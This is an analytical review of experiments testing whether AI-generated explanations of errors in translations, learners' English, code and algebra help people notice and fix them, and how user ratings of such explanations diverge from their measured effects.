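One group saw XCOMET's highlights on the Spanish words. Another read explanations by Meta's Llama 3.3, which averaged about 46 words. Another saw a back-translation, which is the Spanish text translated back into English, in this case by Google Translate. The remaining group saw a table of questions about the content, each with one answer from the English source and one from the back-translation.

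In one example, the English source describes most cases in children as "mild or moderate" and adds that a significant fraction get pneumonia. In the Spanish translation, most cases are "leves a críticos" (mild to critical), and many children develop "severa neumonía" (severe pneumonia). Llama's explanation describes the translation as mostly accurate but notes that the source doesn't specify severe pneumonia, so "neumonía" alone would be better. The explanation is right about pneumonia but leaves out the change from "moderate" to "critical", which is at least as alarming. The back-translation contains both "mild or severe" and "severe pneumonia", so anyone who reads English can find both errors by comparing it with the source.

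This explanation also suggests a correction, deleting "severa". A translator making that change would probably notice "críticos" as well, but a participant who followed the same advice would have sent the neighbour a text saying that most sick children have anything from a mild to a critical case.

### Equal ratings, unequal decisions

The table below combines the group averages with counts of the decisions that participants changed. Each group made 360 decisions.

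| | Highlights | Explanation | Back-translation | Question table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the aid | 0.593 | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.659 |
| Accuracy after the aid | 0.647 | 0.693 | 0.716 | 0.765 |
| Wrong decisions changed to right | 52 | 69 | 68 | 68 |
| Right decisions changed to wrong (over-reliance) | 36 (10.0%) | 48 (13.3%) | 26 (7.2%) | 28 (7.8%) |
| – good translation sent for review | 20 | 31 | 10 | 16 |
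| – flawed translation accepted | 16 | 17 | 16 | 12 |
| Helpfulness rating, out of 5 | 3.83 | 4.39 | 4.39 | 4.39 |

Participants gave the explanations and the question tables the same helpfulness rating, but with the explanations they made less accurate decisions (p < 0.05) and abandoned more of their correct ones. The ratings alone therefore gave no reason to prefer the question tables. Each participant saw only one aid, so none could compare them. The ratings were still of some use, since the highlights came last on both helpfulness and accuracy.

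Accuracy improved significantly with the explanations (p < 0.05), the back-translations and the question tables (both p < 0.001), but not with the highlights. A separate group of 18 people answered everything twice without an aid and didn't improve, so practice doesn't account for the gains. After seeing the aids, the question-table group was significantly more accurate than the highlights group (p < 0.01), but not significantly more accurate than the back-translation group. Ki and colleagues also weighted each decision by confidence, so that a right answer given with a confidence of 4 out of 5 counts as +0.8 and a wrong one as −0.8. On this measure, the question-table group scored higher than the explanation group (0.49 to 0.35, p < 0.05).

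Two of these contrasts are weaker than they look. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount with explanations (5.9 percentage points) as with highlights (5.4), although only the first gain was significant. The question-table group had also started 2.5 points ahead of the explanation group, about a third of its final 7.2-point lead.

Over-reliance here means changing a right decision to a wrong one after seeing the aid. Participants with explanations did this for about one in five of their right decisions, compared with about one in eight for those with question tables. The paper reports no significance test for this difference or for the ratings. The difference in over-reliance is about 2.4 standard errors if every decision is treated as independent, an assumption that overstates the evidence (author's calculation).

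Explanations led participants to correct as many wrong decisions as back-translations and question tables did. They did worse overall only because participants changed more right decisions to wrong ones. This happened 48 times with explanations, and in 31 of those cases the participant sent a good translation for review. That wastes a reviewer's time, but it is much less dangerous than sharing a bad translation, which happened about as often with explanations as with highlights or back-translations. On the flawed translations, participants with explanations were right 68% of the time, almost the same as with question tables (69%).

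A likely reason is that half of the good translations contained a minor flaw, such as a spelling mistake or odd word order. An explanation can describe such a flaw correctly and still mislead someone who doesn't know Spanish, because they can't judge whether the flaw matters without knowing the language.

The rate of over-reliance also depends on how often the aid is wrong. Ki and colleagues chose examples for which each aid pointed to the right decision only about half the time. None of the aids gave an explicit verdict, so the researchers had to infer one. For the explanations, they asked the same Llama model to make the decision, and it was right on 10 of the 20 examples. A participant who always followed the inferred verdicts would have scored 50%, but the group scored 69%. Either people used the explanations with some judgment, or the inferred verdicts poorly reflected how people read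 them. A more accurate explainer would presumably mislead people less often.

### Taking an explanation on trust

One participant described the benefit of the explanations as "Gave me the answers. I don't know Spanish." That is an understandable reason for a high rating, but it also means that this person couldn't have noticed a wrong answer. A participant with the question table wrote, "I could compare the words and make determinations." Highlights gave these users even less to work with than explanations did, because they couldn't read the highlighted words as a translator could. One complained that highlights could help only people who already knew Spanish.

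This fits the argument of *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) that an explanation improves decisions when it helps people verify the advice, and otherwise tends to make them trust the advice whether or not it is right.

Outside translation, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, found a similar mismatch between how people rated explanations and what they decided. They gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Explanations that argued for the answer got the best ratings, and participants called them helpful for understanding how the AI had reached it in 83% of responses. But participants accepted 58% of the wrong answers with these explanations and 54% without any. They also accepted more of the right answers (74% compared with 60%), so the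 explanations mostly made people more likely to accept the AI's answers.

Explanations that argued both for and against the answer did better. Participants called them helpful less often (in 72% of responses), but accepted only 47% of the wrong answers and still accepted 68% of the right ones. With 25 people per group, the drop from 58% to 47% is about 1.6 standard errors (author's calculation), so it could be due to chance.

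In both experiments, people seem to have shifted toward the conclusion the explanation supported. Palod and colleagues showed participants defences of an answer, and the participants accepted more wrong answers. Llama's explanations often pointed out faults, and participants rejected more good translations. Explanations that also gave the case against their own conclusion might reduce these mistaken rejections too, for example by adding that the misspelling doesn't change the meaning.

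Comparing two texts in a familiar language has limits as well. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 people English texts beside versions presented as having been translated into Chinese and back. ChatGPT had actually simplified the texts, and for some participants a researcher had then restored much of the lost content. With simple stories, participants rated the restored versions 0.58 points higher than the simplified ones on a seven-point scale. With passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, the ratings were nearly the same, although the restored versions kept far more of the original's content words. Participants rated overall quality and weren't looking for particular errors, so the result doesn't show that they were unable to find them. But a back-translation of a difficult text may help less than one of a COVID-19 notice.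 Questions about specific facts might help with difficult texts, because the reader would then know what to compare.

### Testing understanding with a game

People who can read a translation but not its source face a similar problem. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 452 museum visitors to match Spanish messages to pictures using English translations. The 63 visitors who knew no Spanish didn't rate faulty translations significantly lower than correct ones, even when the English was visibly odd, as in "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase." This group was small, so the study may have missed a slight difference in their ratings. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who don't know the source language over-rely on translations because they don't know what else to do, not because they are confident in them.

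*Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) studied users' mental models, meaning their understanding of when a system works and when it fails. This is broader than understanding a single error, which is what xTower's raters scored. The researchers tested users' understanding with a game instead of relying on their opinions.

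Forty-five people with varying knowledge of French listened to 16 French passages and read English translations by OpenAI's speech system Whisper. They chose which sentences a professional should retranslate before a language model answered a question about each passage from the English text alone. A right answer earned 12 points, minus a share for each sentence retranslated. In a four-sentence passage, retranslating one sentence left 9 points and retranslating two left 6. A wrong answer lost 6 points. Eleven passages contained an error that would lead the model to the wrong answer, so a participant who requested no retranslations would have finished with −6 points, and one who requested them all with 0 (author's calculation).

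One group had no aid, another saw the system's French transcription of the speech, and another saw error spans marked by XCOMET. The spans were probably better than they would be in practice, because XCOMET had a correct English translation of the speech.

| | No aid | Transcription | Error spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 64.6% | 68.0% | 70.0% |
| Mean score, all players | 46.9 | 49.8 | 38.5 |
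| Mean score, basic French | 39.6 | 34.0 | 41.8 |
| Mean score, intermediate French | 30.0 | 56.7 | 34.1 |
| Mean score, fluent French | 71.0 | 54.2 | 43.0 |

Players shown error spans gave the most right answers but had the lowest average score. Han and colleagues explain that these players often requested a retranslation wherever they saw a highlight, which caught more errors but also wasted points on sentences that were fine. Judging from the averages, players with spans had about half of the text retranslated in the passages they answered correctly, compared with roughly 35% for players without an aid (author's calculation). The researchers call this over-reliance, although, unlike Ki and colleagues, they didn't record decisions before and after the aid.

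Whether this caution was a mistake depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty had been more than about 16 points instead of 6, and everyone had played the same way, the group with error spans would have outscored the group without an aid (author's calculation). The higher penalty might be more realistic for a medical conversation. A low score in this game can therefore reflect caution as well as a poor understanding of the system.

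Transcriptions gave the best average score, but it was only 2.9 points higher than with no aid, and the gain came entirely from the intermediate speakers. The researchers tested for significance only in that group, where transcriptions clearly helped and error spans made no significant difference. Each cell of the table contains only four to seven people, so even this result needs repeating. Han and colleagues suggest that fluent speakers did worse with transcriptions because they read the text instead of listening closely. Players with basic French also did worse, perhaps because they could hardly read the French text.

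These basic speakers are the closest match to the participants who had to judge Spanish translations. Intermediate and fluent speakers got better at choosing sentences during the game, but basic speakers increasingly requested retranslations they didn't need. They scored highest on average with error spans, though only by about two points and in a group of four people.

The scores reflect both what players had learned about the system and what the aid showed them at the time. A final round without aids would separate the two and show whether the intermediate speakers had learned to understand Whisper's mistakes or had only become good at reading its transcriptions.

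## When the error is the user's own: comments on learners' writing and on code

Language teachers and programming instructors often explain errors, and models now write many of these explanations for them. The studies in this section are only comparisons, because the errors are the user's own and not a model's. A learner who made an error may not know the rule that would correct it, whereas a translator usually knows both languages well. Teachers also want learners to avoid the same error next time, so a learner gains little by copying a correction without thinking, even though a translator who did so would still produce the right sentence.

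### Two fields for each comment

Coyne and colleagues collected comments on sentences by learners of English and stored each comment in two parts, an explanation of what is wrong and why, and an edit suggestion for fixing it. This division resembles the one between xTower's two questions. They labeled each edit suggestion as either a direct correction, such as "Change 'eat' to 'ate'", or a hint, such as "Change 'eat' to the past tense". A learner who follows the hint still has to remember the irregular form, and might write "eated".

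Two of the researchers, both with teaching experience, each wrote their own comments on 456 errors in three batches, discussing their disagreements between batches. They made the same choice between a correction and a hint for 62% of the errors in the first batch and 80% in the last. If both had chosen hints at random 41% of the time, the rate in the comments used for the next step, they would have agreed on about 52% (author's calculation). So in the first batch they agreed only slightly more often than chance, even though they followed the same guidelines.

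GPT-4o also wrote comments on errors from the last batch. It received the corrected sentence with the error marked, so it didn't have to find the error itself. Four other teachers, each with at least seven years' experience, judged the comments without being told who or what had written them. They answered separate yes-or-no questions about the explanation and the advice, and gave each comment an overall score.

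| | Human writers | GPT-4o, free text (four versions) | GPT-4o, filling in templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains what is wrong and why | 98.7% | 99.0–99.7% | 94.4% |
| Explains what to do | 100% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Gives a hint instead of the wording | 41% | 0–3% | 40% |
| Overall quality, out of 5 | 4.45 | 4.48–4.50 | 4.18 |

The teachers' ratings don't show the gap between understanding and guidance that appeared in the xTower ratings. One likely reason is that a writer who has to fill in a field called "edit suggestion" can't leave out the advice. It would be easy to add such a field to xTower's format. However, a yes-or-no question doesn't capture small differences, and these teachers were judging on behalf of learners.

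The teachers also accepted hints as sufficient advice. They agreed that every human comment explained what to do, although 41% of those comments didn't give the corrected wording. By contrast, one of xTower's annotators complained that its explanations didn't suggest a correction.

GPT-4o stated the answer almost every time, even though its prompt encouraged hints and included examples of them. Teachers did not give its comments lower overall scores for this, so a developer who looked only at those scores would not notice that the model rarely gave hints, which human writers did in two fifths of their comments. Using templates restored the hints but lowered the quality score, mostly because the model filled in an unsuitable template when no suitable one existed. When it picked the right template, the average score was 4.40.

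### Why a teacher may withhold the correction

Learners who work out a correction themselves practise the rule behind it, which they will need again. *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (2026) cites older classroom research in describing feedback as most engaging when the teacher helps learners rephrase a sentence without immediately supplying the right form.

This only works if there is a rule to practise. The past tense applies to every verb, so a learner who is told to use it can apply that advice to the next sentence. But someone who writes "We put down the fire" needs "put out", and they can't work that out from a rule. A hint such as "use a different particle" would leave them guessing. Teachers seem to take this into account. In earlier research that Coyne and colleagues cite, teachers gave direct corrections for 65% of the errors that no general rule covers, but for only 37% of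 those that a rule does cover.

Many translation errors are like the "put out" error. Nobody can derive "Lawinensuchgeräte" from a grammar rule, and a professional with a deadline gains little from a hint that leaves out the word. Hints make more sense for translation students, who might remember a term better if they had to look it up.

The teacher's aim also changes what counts as evidence. A learner who corrects a sentence right after reading a comment may just be repeating the comment. Fewer errors in later essays aren't conclusive either, because learners sometimes avoid constructions they find difficult. *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* raises both problems. A convincing test would need a new task that requires the construction.

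### What teachers approve and what students like

The 2025 collection included no reactions from students, but the follow-up did. In *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*, Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2026) put GPT-4o's comments into a university English course, with data from 1,899 students. Each comment highlighted an error and showed two short texts, headed "What's wrong" and "What to do". There was no button to apply the change, so students had to edit the text themselves.

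Almost half of the students never opened the grammar feedback. Altogether, students viewed about 13% of the 144,790 comments (author's calculation).

The course alternated between three systems. One built its comments from fixed templates, which nearly always told students what to do but often left out the reason, so it provides a rough test of what the explanation adds. The table's figures for explanations and teachers' scores come from a sample of comments that students had viewed or reacted to.

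| | Fixed templates | GPT-4o, two systems |
|---|---|---|
| Explains what is wrong and why | 41% | 98–99% |
| Gives the exact correction | 84% | 98–100% |
| Teachers' overall score, out of 5 | 3.46 | 4.45–4.57 |
| Students' reactions that were likes | 90% | 94% |

Teachers rated the template comments about a full point lower than the others, but students liked them nearly as often. Perhaps students mainly wanted to be told what to change. However, students reacted to only about 3% of the comments they viewed, and those who reacted may not be typical. The comparison of individual comments was also inconclusive. Teachers gave an average of 4.12 to comments that students liked and 3.83 to the 45 they disliked (p = 0.0625).

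The paper doesn't report whether students corrected the errors. The data could probably be used to find out, because students submitted up to three drafts of each essay and the system recorded which comments they opened. One could check whether an error disappears from the next draft more often after a student has read the comment on it, although keener students would both read more comments and correct more errors.

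*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) summarises an experiment by Meyer and colleagues that gives better evidence on revision. Students who revised their texts with feedback from GPT-3.5 improved by 0.19 standard deviations more than students who were only told to revise. The effect is small, and because the comparison group got no feedback, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of explanations from that of suggestions.

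### Explained programming errors

With code, researchers can check a correction by running the program. In an early experiment, Santos (2024) timed 106 students as they repaired six faulty programs. The students worked from the error message given by the compiler (the software that translates code into a form the computer can run), an explanation by GPT-4 or a handwritten explanation. The explanations by GPT-4, which is now several generations old, beat the compiler's messages in only one of the six tasks. Students performed best with the handwritten explanations, and in this experiment they also rated those highest. A good explanation can evidently speed up repairs.

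*A Large Scale RCT on Effective Error Messages in CS1*, a much larger trial with 8,762 students in an open online course, found a clearer benefit from a model's messages. Students who saw error messages generated by GPT repeated an error 23.1% less often on their next attempt than those who saw standard messages, and needed 34.8% fewer additional attempts to resolve it.

Neither result shows that the explanation itself helped, since a message about code often contains the correction. In the trial reported in *Impact of LLM Feedback on Learner Persistence in Programming* (Zhou, Pankiewicz and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 was supposed to guide students without giving explicit code corrections. Yet the example answer in its prompt includes an instruction to add a semicolon at the end of a particular line. That counts as a suggested correction if the test is whether the reader can copy the change.

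Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned 257 students in a first programming course to receive either the compiler's messages alone or the same messages with GPT-4's feedback. The second group had the feedback only for the first half of the tasks in each module.

| Difference between students with feedback and those without | Feedback on | Feedback off |
|---|---|---|
| Final score on a task, out of 100 | +2.9 (p = 0.041) | +1.6 (p = 0.40) |
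| Tasks solved, percentage points | +2.8 (p = 0.061) | +1.6 (p = 0.32) |
| Tasks with seven or more attempts and no solution, percentage points | −2.5 (p = 0.032) | +1.9 (p = 0.20) |

The feedback helped modestly while it was available, and helped more on the hardest tasks, where it raised the final score by 5.9 points (p = 0.013). Zhou and colleagues conclude that the benefits did not last once the feedback was removed. That fits the last row, where the difference changed direction. For scores and solved tasks, about half of the advantage remained, but the trial was too small to distinguish this from no advantage.

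Whether an explanation helps also depends on the kind of error. *Navigating Compiler Errors with AI Assistance* (2024) found that GPT-4's Polish-language hints seemed to help students learn to fix simple syntax and scope errors. The hints did little for errors in which a value has the wrong type and C# won't convert it automatically. Explaining a missing semicolon practically corrects it, but a student who has had a type error explained must still decide which type the program needs.

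### Explanations that withhold the code

The closest test of an explanation without a correction is *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (Heickal and Lan, 2026), which analysed 6,693 submissions by 215 students in an introductory Python course. All students learned which of the instructor's tests their program had failed. Some also got a short text by GPT-4o mini, and others got an example of an input on which their program would fail, with the correct output. Heickal and Lan call the text a hint, but they instructed the model to give the reason the code was failing and not to suggest changes, so in the terms used for translation it is an explanation.

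Students who received explanations had 2.33 times the odds of eventually solving a problem as students who received only the test results (p = 0.004). The paper describes this as "more than twice as likely", which is wrong unless success is rare. If 80% of students would have succeeded without explanations, odds 2.33 times as high mean a success rate of about 90% (author's calculation). That is still a substantial improvement from a short explanation that contains no code.

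The explanations had no clear immediate effect. The next submission passed more tests than the previous one in 34.5% of cases with an explanation and 31.4% of cases without AI feedback, a difference that wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.50).

The failing examples had no significant effect on eventual success. A third of them were faulty. Even the reference solution failed on 24%, and the student's program was right on another 10%. But valid examples didn't reduce the number of further attempts either. Heickal and Lan think beginners don't know how to work out the cause of a failure from a failing example, which an explanation tells them.

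They describe their results as associations, because students received feedback only after failing. Another reason for caution is that the submissions counted as having no AI feedback, more than 60% of the total, may include optional practice exercises, for which the course never provided it. If students give up more easily on optional work, the explanations would look better than they are.

The programming experiment by Moraru and colleagues found no significant gain in repairs, but the difference favored the rewritten messages. With the standard message, 21 of 35 people (60%) repaired their program, compared with 49 of 68 (72%) who saw either kind of rewrite (author's calculation from the rates for each group). That difference is only 1.2 standard errors.

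One of the four programs accounts for much of the difference between the standard messages and the rewrites. Python's standard message for that program pointed to the wrong line, and only three of nine people fixed the program. The rewrites named the right line, and 11 of 17 people succeeded. For the other three programs, the success rates were 69% with the standard message and 75% with a rewrite. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the rewrites may have helped mainly by correcting the location.

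### The correct answer with and without an explanation

Unlike any of the translation experiments, an algebra tutoring experiment from November 2026 compared people who saw only a correction with people who saw the same correction and an explanation of the error. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, recruited 400 adults who couldn't write an equation for a simple fencing problem. The participants practised on three other problems. In one, 500 feet of fencing has to enclose a rectangular yard with a 10-foot gate, and the answer is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

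After each attempt, one group saw only the correct equation. A second group also saw a general explanation and a diagram. A third group saw all of this and, after an error, two or three sentences by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash about their mistake. Participants in the last group got questions from Gemini instead of the answer, until they found it or had received six replies. One participant left out a whole side of the fence to make room for the gate. After a question from Gemini about whether the gate took up the entire side or only ten feet of it, the participant wrote the correct equation.

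Everyone then took a test with harder versions of the practice problems.

| | Correct answer only | With general explanation | With personal explanation | Guiding questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 41% | 48% | 42% | 54% |
| "Feedback was helpful", out of 6 | 4.18 | 4.43 | 4.77 | 5.03 |
| "Prepared me well", out of 6 | 3.80 | 3.85 | 4.14 | 4.67 |
| Minutes of practice | 6.8 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 13.3 |

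Participants rated the personal explanations 0.59 points more helpful than the bare answer, a difference of about three standard errors, but scored only one percentage point higher on the test (author's calculation). The data are compatible with anything from a loss of 10 percentage points to a gain of 12, so the experiment can't exclude a real effect. Asher and colleagues had predicted that explanations would improve scores, but they found no significant benefit even when they counted the guiding questions as explanations (p = 0.094).

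The guiding questions are hints in the sense used for translation, and participants who got them corrected 64% of their errors. These participants scored 9 points higher on the test than the two groups with explanations, a barely significant difference (p = 0.048). They also spent almost twice as long practising, and the other groups might have caught up if they had practised on a few more problems. The groups didn't differ significantly on two further test questions that went beyond what the practice had covered.

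The test measured whether people could solve new problems, so it bears more on learning than on correcting the immediate error. An explanation can't improve on the bare answer for correcting that error, because anyone who sees the equation can copy it. Explaining a suggested correction has to be useful in some other way, such as by helping the user reject a bad suggestion. This experiment couldn't test for that benefit because all the answers were right.

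Only one of these studies had people rate feedback as a guide to correcting an answer and then recorded whether they corrected it. In *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) had 321 high-school students answer multiple-choice questions in biology. GPT-5 wrote feedback in six styles, all meant to withhold the answer. Before trying again, students rated the feedback, including how useful it was as a guide for revising their answer. This item is very similar to xTower's guidance question.

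A plain explanation worked best, with students correcting 64% of wrong answers on the next attempt. They corrected significantly fewer with a style that added concrete steps and a checklist (p < 0.05), even though they rated its guidance about as highly. This may be partly because the researchers excluded feedback that accidentally gave away the answer, and such feedback was more common in this style than in most. A third style, which added advanced material beyond the question, did worse than the plain explanation on both guidance ratings and corrections.

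## Why a clear explanation may not lead to a fix

In an experiment by Furuhashi and colleagues, biology students rated two styles of feedback about equally as guides for revising an answer, but they corrected fewer answers with one of them. A search found no experiment that makes the same comparison with translators. A clear explanation might fail to produce a fix for several plausible reasons, and the experiments on translation, code and schoolwork support some of these reasons better than others.

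### What the explanation leaves out or gets wrong

The simplest reason is that the explanation doesn't contain the replacement wording. One of xTower's raters found the guidance weaker for this reason, and it probably accounts for much of the difference between the two ratings. It explains missed corrections less well, at least among capable correctors. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment, the large model fixed nearly as many errors when given a description of the problem as when given the exact fix, although the small model did not. A professional translator can also look up most missing words.

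Guidance may also seem weak because an error has several acceptable corrections. The QE4PE translators found more than one good Italian version of "jump through extra hoops", and an explanation that the draft describes a literal jump would leave the editor to choose between them. Sarti and colleagues found that editors agreed only moderately on which words to change, and editors presumably agree even less on what to replace them with.

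However, an error with several acceptable corrections should be easier to fix, since any of them will do. Having several options could therefore lower the guidance rating without lowering the number of errors fixed. Nor can having several options explain why translators missed planted errors such as the lost negation, which has essentially one correction.

Some explanations are wrong. About 41% of xTower's were poor in the qualitative analysis, and Treviso and colleagues list fluent but misleading explanations among the risks of using their model. The English speakers who judged Spanish translations changed 48 right decisions to wrong ones after reading an explanation. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) describes how Scharrer and colleagues found that lay people were more convinced by easy scientific arguments than by difficult ones, and that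 the easy arguments led them to underestimate the limits of their own knowledge. A very readable explanation might have the same effect on someone who can't check it.

Wrong explanations account for little of the gap in xTower's ratings, because the team removed most of them before asking about helpfulness. They matter more for an editor who uses the system with automatic highlights and sees all of its output.

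### What the reader knows and has time for

An expert may not need the explanation, and a novice may not be able to act on it. A Dutch translator who rereads "No significant differences were found" will see what the draft lacks without an explanation. A programming student who learns that a value has the wrong type may still not know which type to use. If this is the main reason explanations don't lead to fixes, they should help people with intermediate knowledge most.

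There is a little evidence for such a pattern. In the speech translation game, only the players with intermediate French scored higher with a transcription, but a transcription isn't an explanation, and the groups were very small. The programming course studied by Heickal and Lan is evidence against it. Its students were beginners, and those who received explanations without any code eventually solved more problems. They could run the program again after each attempt, which let them check whether they had understood.

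Schuff and colleagues argue that researchers should judge an explanation only in relation to a particular group of users. Their extreme example is a perfect explanation in Spanish, which is useless to someone who reads only English. For translation, comparing professionals with students would be a good test. The Leiden project plans such a comparison, but it won't show which group gains more from an explanation, because its three conditions, according to Universiteit Leiden, are editing without help, with highlights and with corrections.

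Reading and checking an explanation also takes time. The explanations of Spanish translations averaged about 46 words, or 12 seconds of reading at 230 words a minute. The Leiden translators spent an average of 69 seconds on a news sentence, so reading one such explanation per sentence would add about a sixth to their time (author's calculation), not counting any checking against the source. In the Intellingo experiment, professionals spent only about one extra second per sentence when suggestions came with explanations, but those explanations were mostly numbers and labels that people could ignore.

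An editor with a deadline can still correct the error that the explanation describes, but may make up for the time this takes by reading the other sentences less carefully, and so miss errors there. An experiment that counts only explained errors would leave out these missed errors.

### What a rater has to guess

Raters who don't edit have to imagine how useful an explanation would be if they did. Even people who have done the task often misjudge how much an aid helped them. The QE4PE translators apparently underestimated how much the highlights helped, while most of the Leiden translators thought the suggestions made them faster, though the measurements didn't show it.

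Because these mistakes go in both directions, guessing makes ratings less reliable but doesn't clearly make them too high or too low. It might still contribute to the gap between xTower's two scores. Raters have just read the text, so they know whether it made sense to them, but they have to predict an answer to the guidance question, and a cautious rater may give a lower score when unsure. This is speculative, but a simple experiment could test it by having half of the raters write a correction before they score the guidance and comparing their scores with the other half's.

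### Three chances that multiply

A simple model shows how much these obstacles could matter. To fix an error without a suggested correction, an editor has to notice it, understand it and find the right wording. Let N be the chance of noticing the error, U the chance of understanding it once noticed, and W the chance of finding the wording once it is understood. Then:

chance of a fix = N × U × W

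All the numbers in the table are invented. The professional's numbers were chosen to give results close to those of the Leiden study, where translators fixed 62.5% of planted errors without an aid and 90.6% with highlights.

| Invented case | Notice | Understand | Find the wording | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner with a highlight | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| The same, with an explanation | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
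| The same, with an explanation and the wording | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Professional without an aid | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| Professional with a highlight | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Professional with a highlight and a perfect explanation | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

The explanation helps the learner a lot, but more than half of the errors remain. Even perfect understanding would raise the chance of a fix only to 0.45, because the learner finds the right wording only half the time. This learner could reasonably rate the explanation high for understanding and mediocre for guidance.

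The professional gains much more from the highlight than from the explanation. A study with eight translators would also have almost no chance of detecting an improvement from 0.89 to 0.92. If professionals are like this, a well-run experiment could find no benefit from explanations that are accurate, clear and popular.

The model fails when someone accepts a suggestion without understanding it. Suppose the learner sees a correct suggestion and copies it without thinking 70% of the time, and otherwise works out the error alone. The chance of a fix is then 0.9 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5), or 0.71, although the learner understands no more than before. Copying a correct suggestion is quicker than understanding it and fixes the error just as well.

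The model also overestimates the benefit of explanations, because it holds W constant when U rises. The errors that someone understands only with help are probably harder, and the wording to fix them may be harder to find. In the learner's case, the explanation adds understanding for 0.9 × 0.35, or about 32%, of all errors. If the learner finds the wording for only a fifth of these instead of half, the chance of a fix rises from 0.27 to 0.33, not to 0.43. When the error is a wrong number, the model underestimates the benefit, because an explanation that mentions the correct number raises both U and W.

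Finally, the formula covers only real errors. An explanation of a false alarm can lead an editor to make a correct sentence worse, and a fair comparison would subtract that harm from the gains.

### Whether ratings predict use

Before xTower appeared, *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility* (Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues, 2022) compared ratings of explanations with the explanations' effects, using multiple-choice questions that require common sense. One version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, was trained only to write explanations, and another was trained to write explanations and choose answers at the same time. Three of the researchers rated explanations for 200 samples by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether each explanation gave a valid line of reasoning.

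The "user" of the explanations was another model, BERT. The team trained it to judge whether one of the five answer options was right, given the question, that option and an explanation.

| Source of the explanations | Rated as valid reasoning | Questions BERT answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.8% |
| GPT-2, explaining and answering | 10.7% | 46.8% |
| GPT-2, only explaining | 28.5% | 46.0% |
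| People | 49.0% | 94.5% |

Explanations from two GPT-2 models helped BERT equally, although raters found valid reasoning almost three times as often in one model's explanations as in the other's. Kunz and colleagues suspect that the worse-rated model helped by adding new material, even when it was false. One question was how an archaeologist felt on seeing artifacts he knew were fake, and the option being considered was "painful memories". The better-rated model's explanation was that painful memories are not a feeling. The other model's explanation was off-topic, about a person who fears being embarrassed, but it may have hinted at a better answer.

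The paper's title is too broad for these results. The explanations written by people were rated highest and were by far the most useful, so the ratings did reflect the largest difference in usefulness. Some of those explanations, though, just state that an option is incorrect, which gives BERT the answer without explaining anything. In the team's other task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the two models' explanations had similar ratings and similar effects, so that task couldn't show a mismatch between the two. The title's claim therefore depends mainly on one comparison between two small models.

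BERT also had training that an editor new to a tool would lack. Its accuracies with GPT-2's explanations come from versions that had trained on thousands of similar explanations and could learn which parts to ignore. Without that training, accuracy was only 25.3% and 23.1%, worse than with no explanation at all.

In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers answer a question, read an explanation by GPT-3 or one of two smaller models, and answer again. Five people answered each question, and the researchers used the majority answer. They called an explanation useful if the answer changed from wrong to right, and not useful if the final answer was wrong. If the answer was right both times, they couldn't tell whether the explanation was useful.

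| | Yes-or-no questions (StrategyQA) | Multiple-choice questions (OBQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 17.8% | 15.3% |
| Not useful | 35.0% | 54.9% |
| Right both times | 47.2% | 29.9% |

These figures make the explanations look less useful than they were. People already had the right answer to nearly half of the yes-or-no questions, so no explanation of those could have counted as useful. People corrected at least a third of their wrong yes-or-no answers and at least a fifth of their wrong multiple-choice answers (author's calculation). Some of those corrections may have come from thinking again, which the study can't rule out because no group answered twice without an explanation. Joshi and colleagues write that many explanations misled people, but their "not useful" category also includes people who were wrong from the start and stayed wrong.

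People then judged the explanations on eight properties, such as grammar, factual accuracy, conciseness and whether the text added new information. Six of the eight were associated with usefulness, but no single property or pair was enough to predict it. The best combination had a log odds of only 0.139. If that figure is the change in log odds, the combination raises the odds of usefulness by about 15%.

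One example shows that accuracy alone isn't a reliable guide to whether an explanation helps readers. The question was whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. The explanation dated the movement to the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early, and gave 1888 as Capone's year of birth. People who read it changed their answer to yes, which is correct, although a careful rater would have marked the explanation down for misdating the movement.

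Whether an explanation helped people answer related questions was a better sign of its usefulness. Joshi and colleagues automated this test by giving the explanation to a language model and checking its answers to the related questions. The result had an association of 0.22 with usefulness to people, where 1 is perfect prediction, compared with 0.04 for the accuracy of the model that wrote the explanation. An association of 0.22 is still weak, but the test relied on a model using the explanation rather than on a judgment of how good it looked.

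Overall ratings of explanations may partly reflect the wrong qualities. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021), crowdworkers judged whether explanations were acceptable and scored their individual qualities. Acceptability correlated at 0.31 with good grammar and only 0.05 with new information. If Kunz and colleagues are right that new information is what helped BERT, raters gave almost no credit for the most useful quality. An editor might value new information less, since it can ruin a medical text if it is false.

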